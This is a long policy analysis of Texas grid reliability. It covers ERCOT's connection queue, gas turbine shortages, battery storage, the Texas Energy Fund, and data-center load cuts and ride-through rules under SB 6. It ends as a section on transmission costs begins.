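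The capacities in the table come from Vegas's slides. The completion rates come from *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study. They show the share of capacity developers requested across the United States between 2000 and 2019 that was operating by the end of 2024.

| Source | Requested in ERCOT (MW) | Share of requests | US completion rate |
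|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 170,945 | 37% | 5% |
| Solar | 161,554 | 35% | 9% |
| Gas | 77,607 | 17% | 17% |
| Wind | 47,991 | 10% | 15% |
| Other | 4,688 | 1% | – |

### Why the queue overstates what gets built

Developers can request a grid connection before they have permits, equipment, a buyer or a lender, and many never get all four. Rand and colleagues found that developers completed 22% of the capacity they requested in ERCOT, compared with 13% nationally. One likely reason for the higher rate is that ERCOT connects new plants without waiting for upgrades to the wider network, then cuts their output when the lines are full. If developers completed 22% of the capacity in the current queue, they would add about 102 GW.

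Developers routinely cancel projects. In November 2025 they canceled 2.3 GW of capacity, while ERCOT approved almost 1.7 GW for commercial operation, according to S&P Global's *Texas power market adds almost 1.7 GW of capacity in November* (2025).

The 5% rate for batteries is out of date because few companies were building large ones before 2020. Texas's recent record is a better guide. Of 453 large battery projects that have left ERCOT's queue, 27% are operating, according to data from the research firm Modo Energy in ESS News' *ERCOT BESS interconnection applications drop 50% in H2 2025* (2026). At that rate, 171 GW of requests would yield about 46 GW of batteries. At the national rate for gas, 78 GW of requests would yield 13 GW of plants, or about 22 GW if Texas outperforms the country on gas by as much as it does overall.

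Requests to connect gas plants rose from 52.7 GW in November 2025 to 77.6 GW at the end of June, accounting for almost all of the queue's growth in those seven months. *Gas power leapfrogs wind for first time in 10 years* (Mulder and Essig, 2026) puts the figure at only 12.5 GW in March 2023 and attributes the rise mainly to data centers, which need power day and night. So the pattern Vegas warned about is already weakening among proposals, though it will take years to change what is on the grid.

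### Gas plants and the wait for turbines

After sunset, Texas still depends on plants that burn fuel. Inside Climate News reported that Vegas told the senators demand was almost 85 GW around 9 p.m. on the day of the July record, and that those plants supplied about 75 GW of it. The article gives the 75 figure in megawatts, which is clearly an error. Reed and Bennett's estimates imply that today's gas, coal and nuclear plants can supply roughly 78 GW after allowing for normal breakdowns, so either nearly all of them were running or Vegas's figure included some batteries.

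Demand at that hour was also higher than ERCOT's forecast pattern would suggest, at about 6 GW below the afternoon peak instead of 12 or 13 GW. If that happened again in 2032, the evening gap in the earlier example would be about 6 GW wider.

A company that wants to build a gas plant now has to wait for a turbine. GE Vernova, one of three dominant manufacturers, had 53 GW of orders and another 63 GW of reserved production slots in July 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). It planned to raise annual output to 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. At those rates, it would need until about 2031 to fill these orders and reservations, which is also the delivery date its customers are getting. The gas plants in ERCOT's queue alone would take almost four years of GE Vernova's present output.

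Its two main competitors also have large backlogs, which reached 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW at Mitsubishi, Jaffe (2026) reported. Siemens Energy had sold all its production until fiscal 2028 and was quickly filling its slots for 2029 and 2030, according to S&P Global. A Mitsubishi executive put the industry's delivery time at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

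GridLab (2026) found that new combined-cycle plants, which reuse their exhaust heat to run more efficiently, often cannot start running before 2030 or 2031. Vegas expects conditions to become much harder around 2028 or 2029. New incentives would come too late for those years unless they went to developers who already have turbines.

Equipment prices have risen along with wait times. GE Vernova's equipment orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more than those of late 2025, according to a transcript of its investor call published by Roic AI. The table compares four Texas plants, using costs from KSST Radio's *Abbott Announces $278 Million Loan for Freestone County Power Plant* (2025), the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces First Texas Energy Fund Loan* and *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan For 570 MW North Texas* (2026), and Walton's *Texas PUC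 approves El Paso Electric’s $500M gas plant* (2026).

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Total cost ($ million) | Cost per kilowatt | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin Oak Creek | 460 | 464 | $1,010 | May 2026 |
| Colorado County | 122 | up to 175 | up to $1,430 | by June 2027 |
| El Paso, for Meta | 366 | about 500 | about $1,370 | 2027 |
| Sherman | 570 | up to 685 | up to $1,200 | 2028 |

Pin Oak Creek is a peaking plant, which is simpler than a combined-cycle plant, and its owner had begun developing it years before. A developer starting now would probably pay more.

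Gas plants' high reliability rating (88% of capacity in Reed and Bennett's winter estimate) depends on fuel reaching them. In its monthly outlook *MORA February 2026* (2025), ERCOT assumed that 7.9 GW of gas, coal and nuclear plants would be out of service on a normal February morning. More than 30 GW failed during Winter Storm Uri. New plants have equipment built for the cold, but they could lose fuel at the same time as the old ones if they draw on the same wells and pipelines.

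### What the Texas Energy Fund has delivered

Texas already subsidizes gas plants. After Winter Storm Uri, lawmakers and voters created the Texas Energy Fund, whose largest program lends to developers of dispatchable plants in ERCOT. A loan covers up to 60% of a plant's cost and runs for 20 years at 3% interest. The law also offered a bonus of up to $120,000 per MW for new plants that connected by 1 June 2026 and up to $80,000 per MW for those that connect within the following three years, according to Power Magazine.

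Developers first applied for loans to build more than 38 GW of gas plants. In August 2024 the PUC chose 17 projects, totaling 9.7 GW, for detailed review, but many soon dropped out. Constellation and WattBridge withdrew almost 2 GW in one week in spring 2025. Constellation cited the cost of a pending air permit, and WattBridge said the loan program added risk, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. By that August the PUC had approved two loans, and companies had withdrawn seven of the 25 applications under review, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas’ $7.2 billion loan program for gas power plants* (2025). Latitude Media's *How the data center boom brought down the Texas Energy Fund* describes filings showing that at least a dozen of the remaining projects had asked for more time by November, often because of turbine shortages.

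The program recovered in 2026. On 5 May, Pin Oak Creek became the first funded plant to connect, and NRG expected to finish a 415 MW expansion in Houston later that month. In October the PUC completed its ninth loan, for a 452 MW plant near Pecos. The nine plants total 5,446 MW, according to figures in San Angelo LIVE!'s *Gov. Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan for 452 MW West Texas* (2026). That is about 6% of the growth in peak demand that Vegas described. The largest of the nine, a 1.3 GW plant in West Texas, should open in 2029.

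It is hard to tell how many of these plants exist because of the loans. Pin Oak Creek and the Houston expansion were under way before the fund existed, according to Latitude Media's *The Texas Energy Fund's first projects are coming online*. Some projects that left the program may still go ahead. Hull Street Energy withdrew a plan for over 1 GW in April 2026 because it had found private financing, though it credited the fund with getting the project started. Nightpeak Energy could not satisfy the state as well as the private lenders and power buyers it needed, because all of them insist on being repaid first if a borrower fails.

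The state could loosen its repayment terms to keep such projects in the program, but this would put public money at greater risk and would not speed up turbine deliveries.

### How long batteries can last

The batteries in the queue could deliver 171 GW, far more than the grid has ever needed, but ERCOT estimates that they would hold 410 GWh, enough for only 2.4 hours at full output. The same energy would supply 41 GW for ten hours or 29 GW over a 14-hour winter night, before losses. These figures assume that companies build every battery in the queue. At the 27% completion rate, the batteries would supply about 11 GW for ten hours.

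ERCOT based its 410 GWh estimate on the average battery duration of projects with signed connection agreements. If developers with newer projects choose batteries that can discharge for longer, the estimate is too low.

Texas's existing batteries run for less time at full power than those in the queue. In early 2026, the state had 13.9 GW of large batteries with 22.9 GWh of storage, enough for about 1.6 hours at full power. Developers had added a record 6 GW in 2025. The first four-hour batteries are now arriving. Modo Energy lists two in Bexar County, of 200 MW and 150 MW, that were due in the first half of 2026, and a third of 120 MW due in late 2027. Together, the three equal about 3% of the early-2026 fleet's power capacity.

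A four-hour battery costs more than a two-hour battery of the same power because it needs twice as many cells. Its owner profits from the extra cells only if prices stay high for more than two hours, and Texas has recently had few such evenings. Longer shortages would make longer storage profitable, but investors would have to expect those shortages years ahead.

Batteries are quick to build, but the large ones now opening in Texas spent a median of 4.1 years in the queue, including about 2.5 years after signing an agreement. At that pace, a battery first proposed in December 2026 would open in early 2031, around the time a newly ordered gas turbine might arrive. The advantage of batteries is that many projects are already most of the way through the queue. Modo expects 40 to 55 GW to be operating by 2029, with the total at the low end if only projects with signed agreements go ahead.

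Growth after that is less certain. New battery applications fell 50% from the first half of 2025 to the second. Annual revenue had dropped from $192 per kilowatt in 2023 to an average of $43 in 2024 and 2025, and federal tax credits were becoming harder to get. At $43 a year, a battery would bring in $645 per kilowatt over 15 years, before interest and running costs. Developers need batteries to cost well below that or higher prices to return.

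### Wind, nuclear power, transmission and plants at data centers

Wind farms, unlike solar farms, can produce power all night, but their output is often low when supply is tightest. If they produced 15% of their capacity, as in the earlier example, all 48 GW of proposed wind farms would add about 7 GW. Mulder and Essig reported that developers have already taken most of the best sites, transmission lines from windy areas are crowded, and federal aviation permits have become less certain.

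Nuclear plants are the most dependable source in Reed and Bennett's estimates, but they will probably contribute little new power by 2032 because reactors take so long to license and build. The queue's "other" category, which includes nuclear, hydroelectric and several other sources, totals less than 5 GW.

New links to other grids could bring in power from places with different weather. They would help least during a storm that covers much of the country, when neighboring grids are also short of power.

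High-voltage lines inside Texas can add to supply by carrying power that would otherwise go to waste. ERCOT plans three major 765-kilovolt lines that would relieve grid congestion in the west of the state. The utility AEP Texas also has a federal loan of up to $3.26 billion toward about 2,800 miles of new and upgraded lines (Walton, 2026, *DOE closes up to $3.26B loan to AEP Texas*).

Some data-center developers are building their own plants to avoid waiting for turbines and grid connections. The El Paso plant in the table will run separately from the grid at first and will use 813 small gas generators of the kind hospitals keep for backup. El Paso lies outside ERCOT, but the method would work anywhere with a gas supply. Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher at the University of Texas, told Mulder and Essig that a year's delay could cost a data-center company billions of dollars, which explains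 why it would accept an unusual design. Building a separate plant reduces the demand ERCOT has to meet, but moving a data center in beside an existing plant does not, because the data center uses power that the plant would otherwise sell to other customers.

### Why investors favored solar and batteries

ERCOT's market favors the cheapest energy. The cost of solar power fell from about $160 per megawatt-hour in 2010 to around $70 in 2024, according to Berkeley Lab figures that Mulder and Essig cite. Federal tax credits improved the return further. Each new solar farm leaves fewer hours for gas plants to run, and batteries compete with gas plants for the most profitable evening hours.

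Vegas told Mulder and Essig that solar, wind and batteries had grown "to the complete exclusion" of gas because the market did not pay for the qualities that make gas useful in long shortages. The market's design is only part of the explanation. Across the United States, including regions that pay plants to be available, S&P Global expected companies to add 38 GW of solar and 22 GW of batteries in 2026, but only 7 GW of gas. Low costs and tax credits were attracting investors to solar and batteries under other market rules too.

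Developers nationwide are shifting toward gas, as they are in Texas. In 2025, requests to connect gas plants to the grid rose 86%, while solar, storage and wind requests fell by 16% to 19%, the American Public Power Association reported.

### Proposals to change the mix

Vegas wants the market to pay plants for their reliability as well as their energy, so that owners of gas and coal plants can count on enough income to build them and keep them running. He has not specified a payment. In 2025 the Texas Senate passed a bill by King, Kolkhorst and a colleague that aimed for half of the generating capacity installed in ERCOT after 1 January 2026 to come from dispatchable sources "other than battery energy storage", according to Energy-Storage.news' *Texas legislation looks to limit renewables and encourage natural gas production*. Companies that fell short would have had to buy credits from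 dispatchable plants. The bill did not become law, but King raised the idea again at the July 2026 hearing. He also thought a pause in building renewables could be useful while gas catches up.

Excluding batteries makes a large difference. Gas and batteries together make up 54% of the queue, so a quota that counted both would require little change in what companies propose, but gas alone makes up 17%. ERCOT counts batteries as dispatchable in its monthly outlooks. By that definition, 58% of the capacity already on the grid was dispatchable in July 2026, compared with 47% without batteries, according to ERCOT's *MORA July 2026* (2026).

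A quota could also reduce the total capacity added while turbines are scarce. ERCOT expects about 8.8 GW of new gas capacity by the end of 2029, or roughly 2.5 GW a year. If half of all new capacity had to be gas, companies could add only about 5 GW a year in total, compared with the 16 GW Texas added in the year before the hearing. Letting companies buy credits would loosen the limit but raise the cost of everything else they built. A pause on solar would not add evening supply either, and it would leave less power for charging batteries and meeting the afternoon peak.

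The PUC has already sent a solar and battery project back to an administrative court and told El Paso Electric to consider gas or other traditional plants, according to E&E News' *Texas sharpens attacks on solar power*.

Coleman, who spoke for the industrial groups, told the senators that 25 years of competition had given Texans better reliability at lower cost. Her groups had opposed the federal tax credits too. At least for future projects, the end of those credits weakens Kolkhorst's argument that Texas needs a subsidy to offset them.

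### Gas or storage

The choice between gas plants and batteries depends on how high demand rises and how long a shortage lasts. The table extends the earlier example for 2032, which includes 8.4 GW of new gas plants and 43 GW of batteries. It shows the total battery fleet needed to cover each shortage, or the additional gas capacity needed if no batteries are added. The figures assume the gap between supply and demand is constant throughout each shortage, which somewhat overstates the need, and that 88% of gas capacity is working.

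| Summer peak (GW) | Shortage | 2.4-hour batteries (GW) | Or four-hour batteries (GW) | Or further gas plants (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Five-hour summer evening | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| 120 | 14-hour winter night | 85 | 51 | 8 |
| 144 | Five-hour summer evening | 80 | 48 | 20 |
| 144 | 14-hour winter night | 225 | 135 | 35 |
| 175 | Five-hour summer evening | 145 | 87 | 55 |
| 175 | 14-hour winter night | 405 | 243 | 71 |

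Storage has the better case for summer evenings unless demand approaches Vegas's figure. With a peak of 144 GW, Texas would need 48 GW of four-hour batteries. Modo expects that much battery power by 2029, though mostly from batteries with shorter durations. In *Clean power helped Texas beat the heat this summer*, Leyden, Brindle and Lloyd (2026) credit solar, wind and batteries with getting the state through the summer. They write for the Environmental Defense Fund, which favors clean energy, but ERCOT's officials agree about July. The case for storage will hold in 2032 only if developers keep building despite low revenue and more of them choose longer-duration batteries.

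Gas is a stronger option than batteries in winter. Even at 144 GW, covering one long night would take more 2.4-hour batteries than the entire queue contains, and the next day might not bring enough sun to recharge them. Gas plants could cover the same night with 35 GW if turbines arrive before 2032 and fuel keeps flowing in the cold. Both conditions are doubtful. The completion rates above suggest that the present queue will yield 13 to 22 GW, including much of the 8.4 GW already in the example, and a fuel failure like the one in 2021 would disable many of the new plants along with the old ones.

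## How data centers behave when the grid is short of power

Texas would need fewer new gas plants and batteries if data centers cut their use on the nights when the grid is shortest of power. The earlier estimates for 2032 assumed that data centers would run at full power throughout a shortage, but Texas law doesn't guarantee that they can. Under SB 6, ERCOT can order many new data centers in an emergency to switch to backup power or cut their use. It must also set up a service that pays large users to reduce demand.

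Data centers can also cut their use too suddenly. A brief dip in voltage can make many of them disconnect at once, which leaves the grid with more power than it can use.

### How large the cuts would have to be

The table below extends the earlier example for 2032. It assumes that batteries spread a full charge evenly over each shortage and that data centers cut their use to close the remaining gap. The percentages are shares of the new load, which is everything above the 111 GW of ordinary demand in ERCOT's April forecast. For simplicity, the table treats all of the new load as data centers running at full power.

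| Summer peak (GW) | New load (GW) | Three-hour summer evening | Five-hour summer evening | 14-hour winter night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 9 | None | None | 7 GW (81%) |
| 144 | 33 | 4 GW (12%) | 18 GW (54%) | 31 GW (95%) |
| 175 | 64 | 35 GW (55%) | 49 GW (76%) | 62 GW (97%) |

With a peak of 144 GW, a 12% cut would get the grid through a three-hour shortage on a summer evening. On a long winter night, nearly every new data center would have to shut down or supply its own power. Whether that is realistic depends on how each site reduces its draw from the grid.

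### Pausing, slowing and moving computing work

A company training an AI model can save its progress, pause and resume hours later. Answering users' questions, known as inference, can't wait in the same way, so a site devoted to training could cut its power use far more than one that serves users. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit, that training accounts for about 30% of a model's annual energy use and inference for 60%.

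Operators can also run chips more slowly or move work to a data center in another region. Google has tested delaying and moving work in response to grid conditions, according to *From Grid to Chip* (2026). Moving work helps Texas only if the other site has idle chips and its grid has spare power, which may not be true during a widespread storm.

EPRI estimates that cooling uses another 30% to 40% of a data center's energy. An operator can chill a building in the afternoon, when solar power is plentiful, and cool it less in the evening. The evening savings last only until the building warms up.

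Tests suggest that data centers can practically cut part of their load. In 2012, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that data centers could typically shed 10% of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. In more recent tests, data centers cut their load by 10% to 40% for two to ten hours, according to *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026). Cuts of that size would cover the three-hour evening shortfall at a 144 GW peak, but they would fall short of the 54% cut needed for five hours.

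A successful test also doesn't mean that an operator will offer the same cut in power use commercially. Contracts with customers often set penalties for slow or interrupted service. In a building with many tenants, the landlord may not control the computers and would have to negotiate who cuts their use and who gets paid. Norris and colleagues say these obstacles, and payments too small to cover the trouble, are reasons why few data centers have joined programs that pay for reductions.

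### Backup generators and on-site batteries

A data center can keep computing and still relieve the grid by running on its own power. Most have batteries that take over the instant grid power fails, but these usually last only minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Larger batteries can run a site for a few hours. They help on a summer evening, but on a winter night they can run out before the shortage ends, as the grid's batteries can.

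Operators commonly store enough diesel to run their generators for a day or more, so generators are the most plausible way for data centers to leave the grid for 14 hours without shutting down. The fuel is a manageable expense. A large generator burns about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, which would cost $280 at $4 a gallon. Icy roads could make it hard to refill the tanks during a storm lasting several days.

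Pollution rules set a tighter limit on backup generators. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told lawmakers that "strict environmental regulations" govern when data centers can run them, according to Community Impact's *Texas Senate bill proposes new standards for state power grid* (2025). SB 6 does not override those rules, so a site that has used up its permitted hours would have to cut its computing instead.

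### Whether the cost of idle chips rules out cuts

The main economic objection to pausing data centers is that AI chips are too expensive to leave idle. Suppose a 1 GW data center costs $40 billion and its equipment stays useful for five years. Each idle hour would then waste about $900,000, or roughly $900 per megawatt-hour not used. That is about four times the highest day-ahead power price of summer 2026, so an operator would have lost money by pausing work. Pausing would save money if prices approached the market's limit of $5,000 per megawatt-hour.

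The reply is that the grid needs help in very few hours. Norris and colleagues, at Duke University, calculated how much constant new load the largest US grids could add without exceeding the peaks they had already served, if the new customers agreed to cut back when necessary. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas and took these steps:

1. They found the highest winter and summer demand in each area and treated it as the most the area could serve in that season.
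2. They added a constant block of new load to every hour. In any hour when the total exceeded the seasonal limit, the new load had to cut the excess. With an existing demand of 80 GW, a limit of 85.5 GW and 10 GW of new load, the cut would be 4.5 GW.
3. They adjusted the block until the cuts averaged a chosen percentage of the energy the new load would use in a year at full power.

The table shows the results for ERCOT. The third column gives each percentage as hours at full power, and the last two columns are averages across all 22 areas.

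| Energy cut per year | New load ERCOT could add (GW) | Equivalent hours at full power | Hours with any cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6.5 | 22 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 10.0 | 44 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 14.7 | 88 | 366 | 2.5 |

In 88% of the hours with a cut, the new load could keep at least half of its power.

At the 0.5% level, idle equipment would cost the $40 billion data center about $40 million a year. Rhodes estimated that a year's delay could cost billions, so an operator who could connect a year sooner by accepting such cuts would probably save money, especially if diesel generators covered some of the hours.

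The Duke estimate has a serious weakness for Texas because it measures demand instead of net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. On the day of the July 2026 record, its method would have shown about 6 GW of room for new load at 9 p.m., even though solar farms were producing nothing by then. Accounting for the lack of solar power on such evenings would add hours of cuts or reduce the new load the grid could serve.

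The study also leaves out transmission limits, and Norris and colleagues caution that their results are not an accurate estimate of how much load a grid can add. This omission is partly offset because the study doesn't count the capacity that grids normally have beyond what their past peaks required. Even the 14.7 GW result is less than a quarter of the 65 GW of Base Load.

*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (2026), a later modeling paper, also finds limited room for growth in Texas. It compares where the United States could best place between 10 and 150 GW of flexible load. In one set of scenarios, the first data centers go to California, the southern Mountain region and Texas. As the total rises, more go to larger power systems, especially in the Southeast. Another modeling paper, *Shift or curtail?* (2026), finds that cutting power use is the cheapest kind of flexibility,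 but that data centers can cut only a limited amount.

In September 2026, Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the software company Emerald AI and others launched the AI Energy Management Alliance, which seeks faster grid connections for data centers that make verifiable commitments to cut their power use when the grid is short.

### What SB 6 lets ERCOT order

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* creates two separate powers to cut large loads in an emergency. It also creates a paid service and sets rules for data centers that connect beside existing power plants.

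| Provision | Which loads | When it applies | Notice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to use backup power or cut | New or expanded loads of at least 75 MW, with backup generators for at least half of their demand | After ERCOT has used all available market services, except those that control frequency | "Reasonable notice" | None specified |
| Cut during ordered outages | Loads on high-voltage lines that connected after 31 December 2025 | When utilities are disconnecting customers | None specified | None specified |
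| Paid reductions | Loads of at least 75 MW that win a competitive offer | Before an expected emergency | At least 24 hours | Set by competition |
| Conditions beside an existing plant | New large loads sharing a connection with a generator registered by 1 September 2025 | During events the PUC specifies | Set by the PUC | Set by the PUC |

Under the first power, the data center chooses whether to start its generators or reduce its use. ERCOT issues the order through the local utility, but only after calling on the customers and plants it pays to help, so the order would come late in an emergency, shortly before outages for everyone else. ERCOT must also treat the reduction as an ordered outage when it calculates prices, so that the prices power plant owners see still reflect the shortage.

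The second power covers outages. Before a new load connects, its utility must have a plan and any equipment needed to cut the load's electricity use. The law exempts critical industrial sites, gas facilities and loads that connected before 2026.

The paid service, still a proposal in July 2026, would suit winter storms and heat waves, which forecasters can usually predict a day ahead. It would help little if several power plants failed without warning. A participant must stay off for the whole emergency or until ERCOT can safely bring it back. The law excludes customers that already respond to wholesale prices or sell another reserve service, so most crypto mines that switch off when power is expensive could not collect a second payment for doing so.

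ERCOT already buys faster grid services, and *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* lists their response times. The fastest requires a full response within a quarter of a second, which a battery or an automatic switch can provide. The faster form of Emergency Response Service allows 10 minutes, and another reserve allows 30, which is enough time for software to pause some computing.

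Crypto miners have used these programs more readily than other data centers because they lose little by stopping. Norris and colleagues report that one mining company earned more in one month from reducing its demand than from mining Bitcoin, and at times cut its load by 95%. An AI company whose customers expect prompt service would need to be paid much more to reduce its demand.

### The Goodnight wind farm case

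On 24 July 2026, the PUC decided its first case on how much a data center beside an existing power plant must cut its power use. The plant was Goodnight Wind, a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle. Crusoe, a data-center developer, wanted to add a 260 MW AI data center in partnership with Google. A 265 MW data center at the same connection was already required to cut its use. The new one would buy only the power it needed beyond the wind farm's output, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*.

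ERCOT recommended that the second data center also shut off completely in an emergency. Together, the two sites would have to cut 525.5 MW, about twice the capacity of the wind farm. Crusoe and its partners called this double-counting. They argued that SB 6 allowed the PUC to require only enough cuts to replace the power the grid would lose when a data center used the plant's output, and that the first data center's obligation already covered that loss.

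The PUC disagreed. If the first data center shut down and the second kept running, the second would use all of the wind farm's output and none would reach the grid. ERCOT also warned that developers could pair a very large data center with a small generator, leaving most of the demand beyond ERCOT's control. Under the order in Docket 59220, the plant's capacity therefore does not limit how much demand can be cut.

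The difference is large when the wind is weak. At 15% of capacity, the wind farm would produce about 40 MW, and both data centers running at full power would need another 485 MW from the grid. If an emergency cut were capped at the wind farm's capacity, the data centers would still draw roughly half of their full demand.

The second data center must disconnect within 30 minutes of being instructed to, and receives no payment for doing so. ERCOT must give an hour's notice, but only "when practicable". Crusoe argued that rapid shutdowns could damage servers and lose data, but the commissioners treated this as a business risk the company had accepted in exchange for a faster connection. They also barred the data center from every program that pays customers to reduce demand, although its owner had objected that this would deprive ERCOT of a resource it could control when supply was tight.

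The owners must ask the PUC to review the conditions after three to five years. The order could be an early template for similar sites, according to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026). But Vegas told senators that SB 6 covers only generators that existed before September 2025, so it would not apply to a new power plant built with a data center.

### When many data centers disconnect at once

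When power is scarce, data centers can be ordered to reduce their demand. They can also disconnect suddenly when the grid has plenty of power, which leaves it with more supply than demand.

Lightning and equipment failures often cause short circuits on transmission lines. Voltage nearby drops for a fraction of a second, until switches isolate the damaged line. To protect their servers, data centers may switch to batteries and backup generators within milliseconds. Power plants keep producing at the same rate, so supply exceeds demand and the grid's frequency rises. The higher frequency can cause more data centers, and then power plants, to disconnect within tenths of a second. Operators have no time to react, according to Parag Mitra of EPRI (Webb, 2026, *Texas takes aim at threat of 'cascading' outages*). Texas is especially exposed because its grid is small and separate, so a given loss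 of demand changes the frequency more than it would on a larger grid.

ERCOT recorded at least 28 incidents between January 2023 and September 2025 in which one or more data centers or crypto mines disconnected. None caused grid-wide problems. Slides from ESIG (2025), an association of power-system engineers, describe 24 incidents, all involving crypto mines. In four of them, the fault disconnected the line that supplied the mines, so better equipment at the sites would not have kept the mines connected. The count may therefore overstate how often computing equipment caused the disconnection, and it provides little direct evidence about AI data centers in Texas.

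The size of the incidents is more worrying. ERCOT once lost about 1,500 MW of load, according to a presentation published by CIGRE USNC (2025), the US branch of an international association of power engineers. Virginia lost a similar amount in July 2024, most of it from data centers, and operators had to reduce generation to restore normal conditions. ERCOT also found that the same dip in voltage affected some sites much more than others.

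ERCOT estimates in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) that outages could begin to spread if a fault disconnected more than 3,200 MW of computing load in one area. An earlier ERCOT study of transmission upgrades (2025) used a limit of 2,600 MW. The newer limit is about 3.5% of the July 2026 demand record and 5% of the 65 GW of Base Load. Webb reported that a few proposed data centers plan to use more than 4,000 MW, so each could exceed the limit on its own.

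Parts of Texas are already close to the point where a fault could cause the loss of more than 3,200 MW of large loads. In mid-2025, computing loads operating in ERCOT's West zone had approval to use 3,055 MW, according to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025). A year later, *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (Cheng and Huang, 2026) identified four groups of large loads where a loss of that size could happen, two in West Texas and two farther north and east, though none yet operated above 3,200 MW. To guard against such losses, ERCOT has lowered the amount of power it allows on some groups of lines, which requires cutting the output of generators behind them, according to ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads*.

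### The rules on staying connected

The PUC voted 5–0 on 9 July 2026 to require new data centers and crypto mines to stay connected, or "ride through", during brief disturbances. The rules took effect on 1 August. They cover sites of at least 75 MW where computing makes up half or more of the demand, according to *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (Gravois, 2026). The table gives ERCOT's final voltage limits.

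| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time to stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | May disconnect |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

A data center can draw less power during a deep voltage dip, but it must generally return to at least 90% of its earlier draw within two seconds after the voltage recovers. If it switches to its own power during the dip, it has only half a second. The rules also require sites to stay connected indefinitely while the grid's frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 cycles per second, and for almost five minutes when it is somewhat outside that range.

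Another provision covers equipment that counts voltage dips and switches to backup power after a set number, as in the Virginia incidents. New sites generally can't use such a counter for dips they must ride through. Equipment that needs one must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds.

The rules don't impose an immediate penalty for a failure, Utility Dive reported. The owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to propose a solution and normally 180 to carry it out. ERCOT can disconnect the site sooner if it poses an imminent risk.

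Developers objected mainly to the cost. Google said compliance could require redesigns costing the industry billions of dollars. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) reports that Jessi Goostree of the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents crypto miners, put the cost at $500,000 to $1 million per MW. That would add 1% to 3% to the cost of the $40 billion data center in the earlier example. It would be a much heavier burden for a crypto mine, which costs far less to build. Goostree also said ERCOT should have studied whether planned transmission lines and new generators could solve the problem. ERCOT says its studies show that transmission upgrades can't remove the risk completely.

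Industrial users and crypto miners also dispute ERCOT's authority to regulate customers. ERCOT argues that its legal duty to keep the grid reliable covers any serious threat to the grid. Katie Coleman, speaking for Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, said the group's members would plan to sue if similar rules affected them. ERCOT intends to propose requirements for other kinds of large loads, so a court may have to decide whether it has that authority.

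The biggest gap in the rules is their exemption for older sites. It covers any data center or crypto mine that was operating or had ERCOT's approval to start by 14 November 2025, and some others that had signed agreements and paid for their connections. Every site in the 28 recorded incidents was already operating by then, so all are exempt unless they make large enough modifications. The rules will still keep the problem from growing as quickly as the load does.

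The first facilities built to the standard will test the new equipment in practice. They were about to start operating in November, according to Cooper (2026) in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells backup systems designed to meet such rules. Texas RE reported that a draft NERC paper recommends using the Texas requirements as a starting point for the rest of North America.

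Ordered cuts in power use need similar care. If data centers reduced their use by 10 GW evenly over 30 minutes, demand would fall by about 330 MW a minute, giving power plants time to adjust. But *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) warns that shared software could make many sites disconnect or return together. Cutting 10 GW at once would be about three times the sudden loss of demand ERCOT thinks the grid can withstand.

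## Who pays for the growth

A data center that cuts its power use on a hot afternoon helps the grid, but under the present rules it can also shift more of the cost of power lines to other customers. Growth can raise household bills through this transmission charge and through the wholesale price of power, which rises for every buyer when supply is short. Transmission and local distribution made up about 40% of the average residential bill in 2025, up from 30% in 2002, according to *The Explosion of Transmission Costs in ERCOT* (Bennett and Piracci, 2026). Bennett and Piracci wrote the paper for the Texas Public Policy Foundation, which favors gas plants over long power lines.

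### Wholesale prices

ERCOT pays every generator the price of the most expensive offer it needs to meet demand. Suppose demand is 80 GW and the last plant needed offers power at $30 per megawatt-hour, so an hour's power costs $2.4 million. If data centers add 5 GW and the next plants offer power at $200, the same hour costs existing customers $16 million and the data centers $1 million.

A Texas home draws about 4 kilowatts in the busiest hours, so each hour at the market's price limit of $5,000 per megawatt-hour adds about $20 to the cost of supplying it. Ten such hours a year would add $200. Power cuts ordered under SB 6 would not bring the price down, because ERCOT must price them as outages.

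Most households don't pay wholesale prices directly. In much of Texas they buy from competing retailers, often on plans that fix the price of energy for a year or more. The retailer buys power in advance and bears the loss if it has bought too little. When the plan ends, the new offer reflects what traders expect power to cost, so a summer of shortages in 2029 could raise many bills in 2030. Bills can also rise before any shortage happens if traders expect one.

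IEEFA recorded low summer power prices in 2026, with little sign of scarcity. Data centers had added demand, but companies had added solar farms and batteries faster. Prices will rise if demand starts growing faster than supply, and they could stay high for years because new gas plants take a long time to build.

### How Texas divides the cost of transmission

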